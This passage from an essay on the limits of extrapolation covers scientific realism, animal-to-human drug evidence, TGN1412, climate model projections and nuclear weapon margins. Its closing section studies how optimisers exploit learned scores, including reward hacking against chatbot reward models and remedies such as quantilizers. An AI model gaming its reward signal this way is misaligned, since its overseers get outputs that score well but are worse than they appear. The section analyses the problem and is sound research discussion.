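Laudan's conclusion undermines beliefs about what exists more than it undermines predictions. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to show that a heat engine's maximum possible efficiency depends only on its highest and lowest temperatures. Physicists dropped caloric and kept the result. They also dropped Newton's instantaneous force, but engineers still use his equations to plan spacecraft routes, because the equations are accurate enough for that purpose whether or not the force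 is real. Laudan's examples still show that past success does not establish how far a theory will hold. Newton's law had worked for nearly two centuries when astronomers began using it to look for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

Defenders of realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true, need to say in advance which parts of a current theory will survive. Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that effective field theories make this possible. The equations of these theories include the distance below which the theories are unreliable, so nobody has to believe what they imply about shorter distances. Physicists can also vary their assumptions about those shorter distances and see which results stay the same. Williams recommends believing in things that physicists can detect or derive in several independent ways. Early in the 20th century, the physicist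 Jean Perrin used this reasoning to argue that molecules exist, since very different experiments gave the same figure for the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance.

Williams gives the example of computer calculations in which physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. A theory that should describe one kind of electron-like particle then describes 16. With a better method, the 15 extra particles appear only in a part of the equations that shrinks as the grid becomes finer, and how they appear depends on how the physicist sets up the grid. The intended particle is the same however the grid is set up. Williams concludes that there is no reason to believe the other 15 exist, even though they appear in the equations.

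Rivat (2021) extends this reply beyond particle physics, arguing that effective theories in many areas of physics have built-in limits. But the philosopher Laura Ruetsche identified a gap in the reply. According to *Challenges to Effective Realism*, a thesis that defends the approach, she worries that physicists may not vary their assumptions across a wide enough range of theories. A result that is the same in every quantum field theory with certain symmetries may not hold if the true theory is of some other kind. Newton's followers could have shown that a prediction was unaffected by any number of unseen planets and still have been wrong about Mercury. The thesis responds with scientific evidence that restricts the possible theories. This response is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on particular facts, as Norton thinks every induction does, rather than on a general guarantee.

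### What physical laws need from the world

Nancy Cartwright objects to extrapolating physical laws because, she argues in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) and *The Dappled World* (1999), they hold only in special arrangements, where a few causes operate and something shields them from the rest. Engineers and experimenters build most of these arrangements. The solar system is a rare natural one, since it has one dominant mass and even the nearest stars pull on the earth with less than a ten-billionth of the sun's force. Her contrasting example, from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote blowing about in a windy square. No one can use Newton's laws to predict where it will land, and she sees no reason to assume that they govern its path.

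Most physicists would say that the laws govern the banknote, and that the only obstacle to predicting its path is ignorance of the air's motion. Carroll's argument supports them, since the molecules in a gust collide at energies well inside the tested range. Cartwright can answer that the tests took place in shielded arrangements, so applying the results to the square is an extrapolation. Weather forecasting counts against the strongest version of her view, because physics-based models apply general laws to the open atmosphere and make useful forecasts days ahead. But those models also rely on adjusted formulas for clouds, roughly as she would expect.

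The successes in physics depended on several conditions that do not hold for every subject. The laws are the same in different places and at different times, so a test in one laboratory counts as a test everywhere. Events at very different scales mostly do not affect each other, so physicists can ignore what they do not know about very high energies. The size of the remaining error depends on a quantity they can calculate, such as E/Λ or GM/(c²r), so they can tell how far a new use is from the old tests. Few causes are important, and their effects combine in a known way, so Le Verrier could add up the pulls of the known planets and attribute the remainder to one more planet.

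Laudan's objection doesn't challenge any item on this list, but he denies that the items justify belief in the hidden causes a theory describes. Ruetsche and Cartwright each challenge a different item. Ruetsche doubts that physicists have considered every way unknown physics could affect the scales they have tested. Cartwright denies that the causes are few and separable outside special arrangements. The Castle Bravo nuclear test gives her objection some practical force even if she is wrong about the laws, because the designers could rely on nuclear physics at every step and still had to know every reaction that mattered.

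## Extrapolating where full tests are impossible

Only a few causes act on a planet, and physicists know how to add up their effects. Researchers in medicine, climate science and nuclear weapons deal with many more causes, and they often cannot run the test that would settle the question. Medical researchers may not feed people a suspected carcinogen to test it, climate scientists have no second Earth to experiment on, and the United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. Researchers in all three fields therefore combine a track record from somewhat different conditions with what they know about mechanisms and background theory.

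### From rats and mice to people

Aflatoxins are poisons made by moulds that grow on stored food. The most potent, aflatoxin B1, causes liver cancer in rats but has not been shown to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but this evidence was ambiguous because many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer.

One way forward is to find out which animal shares the relevant mechanism with people. But to know that the mechanism is the same, researchers seem to need to know already how aflatoxin causes cancer in people, in which case they would not need to test it on rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

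Steel proposes a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. Several of these steps may come before a bottleneck, a later step through which every effect on the outcome must pass. In that case, comparing the bottleneck may be enough, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

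For aflatoxin B1, the comparison went as follows:

1. In a first phase of metabolism, the body converts the poison into another compound. Rats, mice and humans all do this in a similar way, and mice do it faster.
2. In a second phase, the body can neutralise the product. Mice do this extremely well, but rats and humans do not.
3. In rats, the surviving product binds to DNA in liver cells, at places that contain the base guanine.
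4. These cells develop unusually many mutations of one particular type. Researchers found the same type in human cells in the laboratory.

Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott adds that human cells had more of the bound DNA than rat cells, which suggests that the effect in rats might be a lower limit for people. But Trott notes that the setting might explain the difference, because the human cells were in dishes and the rat cells were in living animals.

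### Whether the method escapes the circle

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel's method does not solve this problem. The similarities between rats and humans in the first and second phases were both found in studies that included humans. Those human studies, they say, make the rat study redundant.

This objection seems too strong. Howick and colleagues point out that the second comparison relied on human blood samples and did not measure anyone's health. Such samples can show how human tissue processes aflatoxin, but not that the processing ends in cancer, which the rat study showed. The conclusion needed both studies, so neither was redundant.

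Their other objection is harder to answer. A researcher who compares only the bottleneck must know that nothing bypasses it, and Howick and colleagues doubt that researchers usually know this. Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives because they suppressed extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death after a heart attack. In a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 4.5% of treated patients died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had also activated an unsuspected harmful mechanism.

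Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, also notes that the effect of something new is harder to predict, because it has left no traces in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Studies had even found that the association remained after allowing for hepatitis B, so the animal work helped to explain an effect that researchers had probably already observed.

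Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in another country where no one has received them. Existing health data cannot show whether people there will hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. Khosrowi suggests checking parts of the mechanism separately, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. The residents' answers may be unreliable, but they provide some information without a full trial.

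Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, asks when it is worth drawing conclusions about people from animal studies. Suppose the best direct study of people would give a conclusion a 70% chance of being right, and an animal result has an 85% chance of carrying over to people. To do as well, the animal study must be at least 82% reliable, because 0.85 × 0.82 is about 0.70. Reiss would start with the claim about people and ask what evidence bears on it, including evidence from animals. The aflatoxin researchers did roughly this by using human and animal studies together.

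### Why mechanisms are better at blocking an extrapolation

In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) consider it highly questionable to justify extrapolating from one population to another with evidence that the two share a mechanism. They consider evidence that the mechanisms differ a reliable reason not to extrapolate.

Justifying an extrapolation takes more knowledge than blocking one. A researcher can block it by finding one relevant difference, but to justify it must check all or most of the steps where a difference is likely and rule out other mechanisms that could mask the effect. For example, exercise burns calories in everyone. It made soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but it may not do so in people who can eat more when it makes them hungry. Overlooking a mechanism like this could easily make a prediction of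 weight loss wrong, but an overlooked mechanism is much less likely to cancel a known difference exactly.

The arthritis drug benoxaprofen shows how blocking could have helped. It worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed some elderly patients when doctors began prescribing it. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues argue that doctors should have suspected the danger from this alone.

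A blocked extrapolation shows only that the original study is no longer a good reason to expect the effect, which may still exist. *Across the Boundaries* and later work also contain successful positive extrapolations, such as the aflatoxin case. Pérez-González and Iranzo accept several of these but found very few in the social sciences.

Knowing a mechanism can also give a reason not to extrapolate from a discouraging result. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how the first statin, compactin, failed to lower cholesterol in rats, and its developer largely abandoned it. The chemist Akira Endo continued to study it and found that rat livers respond by making more of the enzyme that the drug inhibits, which cancels its effect. He therefore had a reason to expect better results in species without that response. Compactin then worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins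 are now a standard treatment for people. Endo's explanation showed that the rat results were poor evidence that the drug would fail in humans, although it did not establish that the drug would work in them.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody developed by the company TeGenero to treat autoimmune diseases and a form of leukaemia. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within minutes the men began to suffer a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release a flood of signalling molecules and inflame the body. Their organs began to fail. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six survived, but some had permanent injuries.

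TGN1412 binds to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. T cells normally also need a signal through another receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them largely through CD28. Animal studies suggested that this would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

TeGenero had a mechanistic reason for using monkeys. Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010) reports that the company believed the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical in the monkeys and in humans, and that laboratory tests showed the antibody bound to both with similar strength. Later reviewers reported small differences in the receptor. The monkeys received weekly doses of up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks without apparent harm.

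In humans, the cells mainly responsible for the cytokine storm were effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that macaques' T cells lose CD28 when they develop into this type, while human ones keep it. The antibody therefore had nothing to bind to on the macaques' effector memory T cells. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* notes that nobody knew this in 2006. This difference may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land?* (2024) argues that researchers also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody.

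In Steel's terms, the researchers had compared too early a step, and comparing what the T cells did after binding would have been more informative. After the trial, Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, found that the antibody caused a long-lasting calcium signal in human T cells but not in those of cynomolgus monkeys. They also found that the human cells then produced large amounts of inflammatory molecules. But tests on human cells can also fail to reveal a danger, as TeGenero's own tests on human white blood cells did before the trial.

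The choice of dose also depended on which ground the researchers used. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, reconstructs the calculation from the monkey record:

1. The highest dose without harm in monkeys was 50 mg/kg.
2. Adjusting for body size gives an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg.
3. The usual tenfold safety factor reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg.
4. The developers used a factor of 160 instead, which gives 0.1 mg/kg.

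The alternative is to calculate from the drug's mechanism how much would start to have an effect. If the blood contains far more antibody than receptors, the fraction of receptors with antibody bound to them is about:

concentration / (concentration + K)

K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, 1.88 nanomoles per litre for TGN1412. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg gives a 70 kg man an initial concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, so the fraction of receptors occupied is 18.7/20.58, or about 90%. The volunteers' first dose therefore had close to the maximum possible effect on the receptor. Occupying only 10% of the receptors would have required a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundred times smaller. The apparently generous safety factor of 160 was applied to a number from an animal that lacked the relevant response.

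CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a government-appointed group of experts later recommended that researchers in trials of this type give the first dose to one person and wait. In London, the first man was already ill when the sixth received his infusion.

Waiting helps less when the harm is slow. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study in which 43 patients took it for two or four weeks at first showed no liver damage. In the next trial, the first case of severe liver damage appeared in the 13th week. Researchers stopped the drug, but five patients died. Woodchucks with hepatitis B later developed similar damage, starting in about the 12th week, so a longer study in the right animal might have given a warning.

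### How past climate projections turned out

A climate model is closely related to a physics-based weather model, but it simulates decades or centuries. It projects how averages and extremes will change, rather than forecasting the weather on a particular day. To make these projections, modellers must assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that occurred after each was published. Ten of the projections were statistically consistent with that warming.

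A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because it was given the wrong emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5 watts, but forcing actually rose by 1 watt and the climate warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the model's response was right because both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.6°C per watt.

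After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known projection it improved is the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by NASA scientist James Hansen. That scenario projected about 50% too much warming, largely because it assumed that more methane and certain industrial gases would enter the atmosphere than actually did.

These projections were made before the outcomes were known, and the earliest came when the world had not warmed noticeably for decades. But the 17 projections came from only 14 models, and the correction relies on uncertain estimates of past forcing. The comparison also covers only the global average temperature, so a model that did well on it could still be wrong about rainfall in India.

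### Why a good fit is weak evidence for a much warmer world

Two models can match past warming for different reasons. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, tiny particles mostly from burning fuel, cool it by reflecting sunlight. Scientists know the warming effect of greenhouse gases much better than the cooling effect of aerosols. The table shows two invented models, both with aerosol effects within the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, considered plausible in 2021.

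| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far (watts per square metre) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Warming per watt (°C) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Warming with greenhouse forcing of 6 and no aerosols (°C) | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Both models fit the past equally well. Real models have shown this pattern. In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl reported that total forcing varied by a factor of two across a set of models, and that the models most sensitive to forcing tended to have the least forcing. Modellers also know the temperature record when they adjust their models, so a good match may partly reflect those adjustments.

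The response per watt may also change as the planet warms. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, and clouds may thin or shift. The World Meteorological Organization reported in January 2026 that the previous three years had averaged about 1.5°C above the level of the late 19th century. Projections for 3 or 4°C of warming therefore depend on conditions well outside those measured with instruments.

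### Fit, agreement and physical understanding

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as projecting global warming by 2100 to within half a degree. She rejects asking whether the model is correct, since every model simplifies. How well a model matches past rainfall may be irrelevant to that projection, but how well it matches the past response of clouds may be important.

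Scientists often become more confident in a result when many models agree on it, but Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) concludes that agreement among the climate models of that time did not in general justify much more confidence. If there were good reason to think that at least one of 20 models was adequate, there would be good reason to trust a result common to all 20. But modelling groups contribute whatever models they have built, without choosing them to cover every possibility, and the models often contain the same assumptions and even the same computer code.

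*Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) considers how well background knowledge supports a model, in addition to the model's fit with past data and agreement with other models. Where a climate model relies on simplified formulas, as it does for clouds, scientists can ask whether each formula represents a process they understand or only reproduces past data. A projection is more credible if scientists understand the process behind it and that process will still operate in a warmer world. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so there is a physical reason to expect it to keep amplifying warming.

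Baumberger and colleagues describe the three considerations as reasons in an argument that a model is adequate, which further evidence can strengthen or weaken. They do not claim that the three together guarantee adequacy.

The IPCC's 2021 report used this approach to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. In the latest large generation of models, sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and several models had higher values than almost any in the previous generation. The report combined evidence about individual processes, the temperature record and ancient climates, rather than simply averaging the models' values. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

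Ancient climates extend the range over which models can be tested. Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran CESM2, a leading American model with a sensitivity of about 5.3°C, under the conditions of the Eocene, a hot period about 50 million years ago. They reported in 2020 that the simulated world was much hotter than is consistent with the geological evidence, although the model had reproduced the warming of the 20th century well. In later work on the last ice age, the group found that changing how the model treats clouds improved its simulation and reduced its sensitivity. These tests are also uncertain, because researchers must estimate both the temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide from chemical traces and fossils.

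More recent evidence has also counted against models with low sensitivity. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that these models do not reproduce how quickly the earth's energy imbalance (the difference between the energy it absorbs and emits) has grown in satellite measurements since 2001. Most models, whether their sensitivity is high or low, simulate warming in the eastern tropical Pacific in recent decades, where the ocean has cooled slightly or barely changed. Scientists still disagree about whether this mismatch is due to a chance fluctuation or a fault in the models. A fault could affect regional projections more than global ones.

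### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and it designed its current weapons during that period. Each weapon differs more from what was tested as its plutonium and plastics age and as engineers replace parts. The weapons laboratories now rely on computer simulations, old test data, inspections of stored weapons, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

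In the early 2000s, the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories adopted a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each important stage of a nuclear weapon's explosion, they estimate the margin M by which performance exceeds the minimum the weapon needs, and the uncertainty U in that margin. They then calculate M/U, which should be comfortably greater than 1.

For example, a modern weapon has a first stage, the primary, which must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose that the second stage needs 6 units of energy and simulations predict that the primary will supply 9, so M is 3. (Real values are secret.) Suppose also that the simulation could be wrong by 1.2 units, ageing and manufacturing could change the output by 0.9, and the requirement of 6 could itself be wrong by 0.8. If these errors are independent, U is:

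√(1.2² + 0.9² + 0.8²) = 1.7

M/U is then about 1.8. If the errors could all go the wrong way together, U is their sum, 2.9, and M/U is only 1.03.

The meaning of the ratio also depends on what U represents. If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.8 implies about a 4% chance that the primary falls short if U is one standard deviation, and about a 0.02% chance if U is two. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the laboratories had not yet agreed on how to define and calculate these quantities.

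Critics raised a more basic question about errors that nobody has thought of, which cannot be on the list. In the example, an overlooked independent error of 2.5 units would raise U to 3.0 and reduce M/U to just below 1, but the laboratories would still report a ratio of 1.8. The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out caused an error 4.5 times their stated uncertainty.

Simulations that fit old tests can hide such gaps. Nuclear test data appeared to violate the conservation of energy, a discrepancy known as the energy-balance problem, and for decades weapons designers adjusted their simulations to compensate. Such an adjustment may work for weapons similar to the tested ones, but there is no reason to trust it for others. In the 2000s, a team led by the physicist Omar Hurricane at Livermore explained the discrepancy, so designers could replace the adjustment with physics.

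The laboratories also look for errors they may have missed by using simulations to reproduce old tests and by having the two design laboratories review each other's work. They can also age materials artificially. Plutonium damages itself through radioactive decay, so researchers added a faster-decaying form of it to samples, which made them age many times faster than normal. In 2006, JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, used such evidence to conclude that the plutonium in most primaries should last at least 100 years. The ageing experiment assumes that fast ageing does the same damage as slow ageing. Researchers can partly check this assumption about mechanism against old weapons.

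None of these methods quantifies the unknown errors. A National Research Council committee endorsed the overall approach in a 2009 report but emphasised that the results still depend on expert judgement. A large margin can absorb some errors that nobody has listed, but no calculation shows how large the margin needs to be.

### What each field does when the grounds disagree

In medicine, researchers can usually settle a disagreement with a further test, because they can run a small trial in people even when a large or dangerous one is impossible. When the trial of heart drugs contradicted the mechanism, doctors stopped using the drugs in such patients. Before a trial, the priority is to avoid harm. The European regulator's 2007 guideline for high-risk drugs told developers to estimate one first dose from animal safety tests and another from the drug's mechanism, and normally to use the lower.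 Under that guideline, the first dose of TGN1412 would have been about 0.001 mg/kg.

Climate scientists cannot test their predictions on a small scale first or wait for the result, so they have to weigh conflicting evidence. In 2022, Hausfather and colleagues advised researchers not to treat all climate models as equally likely when some predicted more warming than other evidence supports. The IPCC had already given those models less influence on its main projections. But it also kept high-warming cases for governments to consider, because even an unlikely outcome can matter to someone building a sea wall. A model that is a poor basis for the best estimate may therefore still be useful for choosing the safest assumption.

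Unlike the others, weapons engineers can change the object until the evidence covers it. If the margin of a primary shrinks, they can replace its tritium gas more often or rebuild a part to the original design. In the 2000s they considered a more radical change, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have had larger margins than existing weapons but had never been tested as a complete design. Its supporters gave more weight to the calculated margins, while its critics gave more weight to the test record of the old designs. Congress cut off its funding before anyone built it. For the W93, a newer warhead planned for submarines, the government says the key nuclear components will be based on designs it has already deployed or tested.

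## When an optimiser chooses the inputs

Engineers and doctors usually choose which cases to put to a model, but sometimes an optimiser does. An optimiser is a procedure that searches many options for the one with the best score, and the score is often a model's prediction. Chemists use one when they let a program propose molecules, and so do companies when they train a chatbot to write answers that a second network rates highly.

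Someone who uses a model on ordinary cases needs it to be right about most of them. An optimiser may run the model on a million cases and return only the one with the highest prediction. If the model badly overrates a few cases, the optimiser is likely to return one of them, so good average accuracy is no longer enough.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a bias that arises even if every prediction is right on average. Call the option with the highest prediction c and the option that is really best b. Then:

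predicted(c) − true(c) ≥ predicted(c) − true(b) ≥ predicted(b) − true(b)

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest prediction, c, does no better than predicted on average. Let b be the option that is actually best. The disappointment from choosing c is c's predicted value minus its true value. This is at least c's predicted value minus b's true value, because b is at least as good as c. That difference is in turn at least b's predicted value minus b's true value, because c has the highest prediction. Which option is b does not depend on the prediction errors, so if the predictions are unbiased, this last difference averages zero. The disappointment from choosing c must therefore average zero or more.

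If three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it. For three options spaced one unit apart it is 0.54, even though the optimiser picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors shared by all the predictions also reduce the disappointment, because they don't favour any option.

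If all the errors are of similar size, the option with the highest prediction may still be the best choice, even if it performs worse than predicted. The risk of a poor choice is greater when the errors are larger in some places than in others, as they usually are beyond the tested range.

### A search that leaves the tested range

Suppose an optimiser searches 10,000 options, all with a true value of zero. Of these, 9,900 lie inside the model's tested range, and their prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 lie outside that range, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5.

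The largest of 9,900 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 100 draws is only about 2.5 standard deviations above it. But the standard deviation is 5 for the 100 untested options and 1 for the 9,900 tested ones, so the largest draw averages about 12.5 above the mean for the untested options and 3.85 for the tested ones. Although 99% of the options are tested, the chance that the search picks one of them is therefore only about one in a billion.

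The problem would be hard to see in an average score, because the root-mean-square error over all 10,000 options is 1.11, compared with 1 for the tested options alone.

In this example the search loses nothing, because every option is equally good. But suppose the untested options are really 3 points worse than the rest. The highest prediction among them is still about 9.5, so the search picks one and loses 3 points. Searching more options can therefore make the result worse. A search of only ten options chosen at random would probably have avoided the loss, because there is less than a 10% chance that the ten include an untested one.

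### Experiments with learned scores

Researchers have seen this happen with reward models, networks that predict which of a chatbot's answers people will prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known experiments in 2022. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and searched for answers that these proxies rated highly. As the search became stronger, the gold model's scores for the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising.

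One simple search is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Researchers measure its strength as:

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.4 for ten answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score initially rose in proportion to √K, but they found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data for the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward is at most about:

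σ√(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. With a million comparisons and p equal to one in 1,000, ln(pM) is 6.9, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 2,700 answers, and searching beyond that gains nothing. A thousand times more data would double the useful K but raise the maximum gain by only 41%.

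To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992. A straight line in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571). The trend persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons. But the judge was again a network rather than people, and they did not train a chatbot on the proxies' scores.

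In the theory, the proxy makes the best possible use of its data, so searching past the limit wastes effort but does no harm. Real proxies presumably do worse because they also have systematic errors like those in the example above. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown a rise followed by a fall to be inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N. It also reports a similar decline in training methods without a separate reward model.

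Designers of molecules, materials and machines face the same problem when they fit a network to records of past designs and use it to search for a better one without running new experiments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of this work, warns of "objective hacking" in regions where the network is extrapolating. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models to counter it. During training, they ran a few steps of a search and trained the network to give lower scores to the designs the search reached.

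That correction covers only the inputs a short search reaches. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) points out that these are a small, local part of the inputs outside the data, and proposes a more general penalty to suppress erratic predictions at unfamiliar inputs. The problem remains open, and *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still says the key difficulty is that the best designs may lie where the data are thin and the network is unreliable.

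### What a search does to each ground

A track record supports claims about cases like those tested, but a search returns unusual cases. Even the chemist's clean record on 1,000 molecules is consistent with thousands of errors among ten million, and the 100 highest predictions could all be wrong.

The chemist could instead keep a record of the search's own proposals. If laboratory measurements confirm 300 proposals in a row, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such proposals fail. This record is relevant only to the same search, and it no longer holds if the chemist runs the search for longer, improves the program or gives it a new family of molecules.

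When researchers understand only part of a model's mechanism, an optimiser can exploit the rest. In the earlier example, the network computes g as the sum of two parts. Suppose researchers have explained only the part that returns x, which accounts for every test result. A search for the load between 1 and 10 with the greatest predicted stretch will choose 10, where the network returns 1,522. The explained part contributes 10 of this and the unexplained part 1,512. The search needs no information about the network's parts to exploit the unexplained one, because that part produces the highest predictions.

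Background theory can protect a search if it limits the error on every option the search can reach. Suppose that no prediction is wrong by more than ε. If c is the option chosen and b the best one, then:

true(c) ≥ predicted(c) − ε ≥ predicted(b) − ε ≥ true(b) − 2ε

If the model's error is at most ε for every option, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best, however many options there are and however extensive the search. A single exception can break this guarantee, because the search may find it. A bound on the average error, or one that holds for 99.99% of options, is therefore not enough.

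Newton's laws meet the standard for a program that plans spacecraft routes, because their error is small and can be calculated for every route the program could produce. Proofs based on a network's mechanism also meet it, because they cover every input, but so far they have been achieved only for very small networks. For large networks, people have to change how the optimiser searches or check what it finds.

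### Penalising uncertainty

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each prediction with a prior estimate, giving less weight to predictions that are less reliable. Suppose that true values typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the prediction error has standard deviation s, the best estimate of an option's true value is:

prediction / (1 + s²)

A prediction of 3.85 inside the tested range shrinks to about 1.9, and a prediction of 12.5 outside it, where s is 5, shrinks to about 0.5. The search now ranks the tested option higher.

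This works only if someone knows that s is 5 outside the tested range, where nobody has measured the errors. If the user assumed that s was 1 everywhere, the 12.5 would shrink only to 6.25, and the optimiser would still choose it. Ben-Haim raises the same problem when he asks where the required probabilities come from.

Machine-learning researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. But networks trained on the same data may make the same errors, and the optimiser will then favour inputs where they do. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

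A cruder method is to keep the search near the data. In a study of glider wings, *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the optimiser could choose only wings whose distance from their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data was below a fixed limit. The designers used 60 further runs to test whether this limit and their allowance for error were strict enough. Distance is easier to measure than uncertainty, and the limit still holds when a network is confidently wrong. However, it prevents the optimiser from proposing a radically better wing. Closeness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a small change to a wing can make the airflow separate from it.

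### Limiting the search

Another remedy is to search less hard. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of some trusted set of actions, such as things people have done. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, so no action is more than ten times as likely as it would be in a random pick from the whole set. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of such a pick, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

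The table applies this to the 10,000 options above.

| Where the choice comes from | Chance of picking an untested option |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 options | 1% |
| Top 1,000 predictions | 4% |
| Top 100 predictions | 31% |
| Top 10 predictions | over 99% |

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to cross a hill to reach a finishing line, but the score rewarded it only for being far to the right. An ordinary optimiser kept the car on the right-hand hill, so it never finished. In all three tasks, quantilizers based on human play did better on the true goal than optimisers. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one task, where they drew on the top 1% of the play, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the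 score overrating actions rather than underrating them. If the score can underrate actions without limit, imitation gives the better guarantee.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can be up to ten billion times as likely as in the trusted set.

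Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation as a safety measure, because doing so restricts all of a system's planning and so reduces performance too much for the safety it adds. The objection is fair when people want the system to find something far better than they could. It is weaker when a modest improvement is enough, since the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that searching past the limit set by the data gains little anyway.

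### Checking proposals independently

A chemist can make the proposed molecules and measure how tightly they bind, so the optimiser's curse wastes only money and time. The search is still useful if half the proposals fail, provided the test is cheap, safe and independent of the model.

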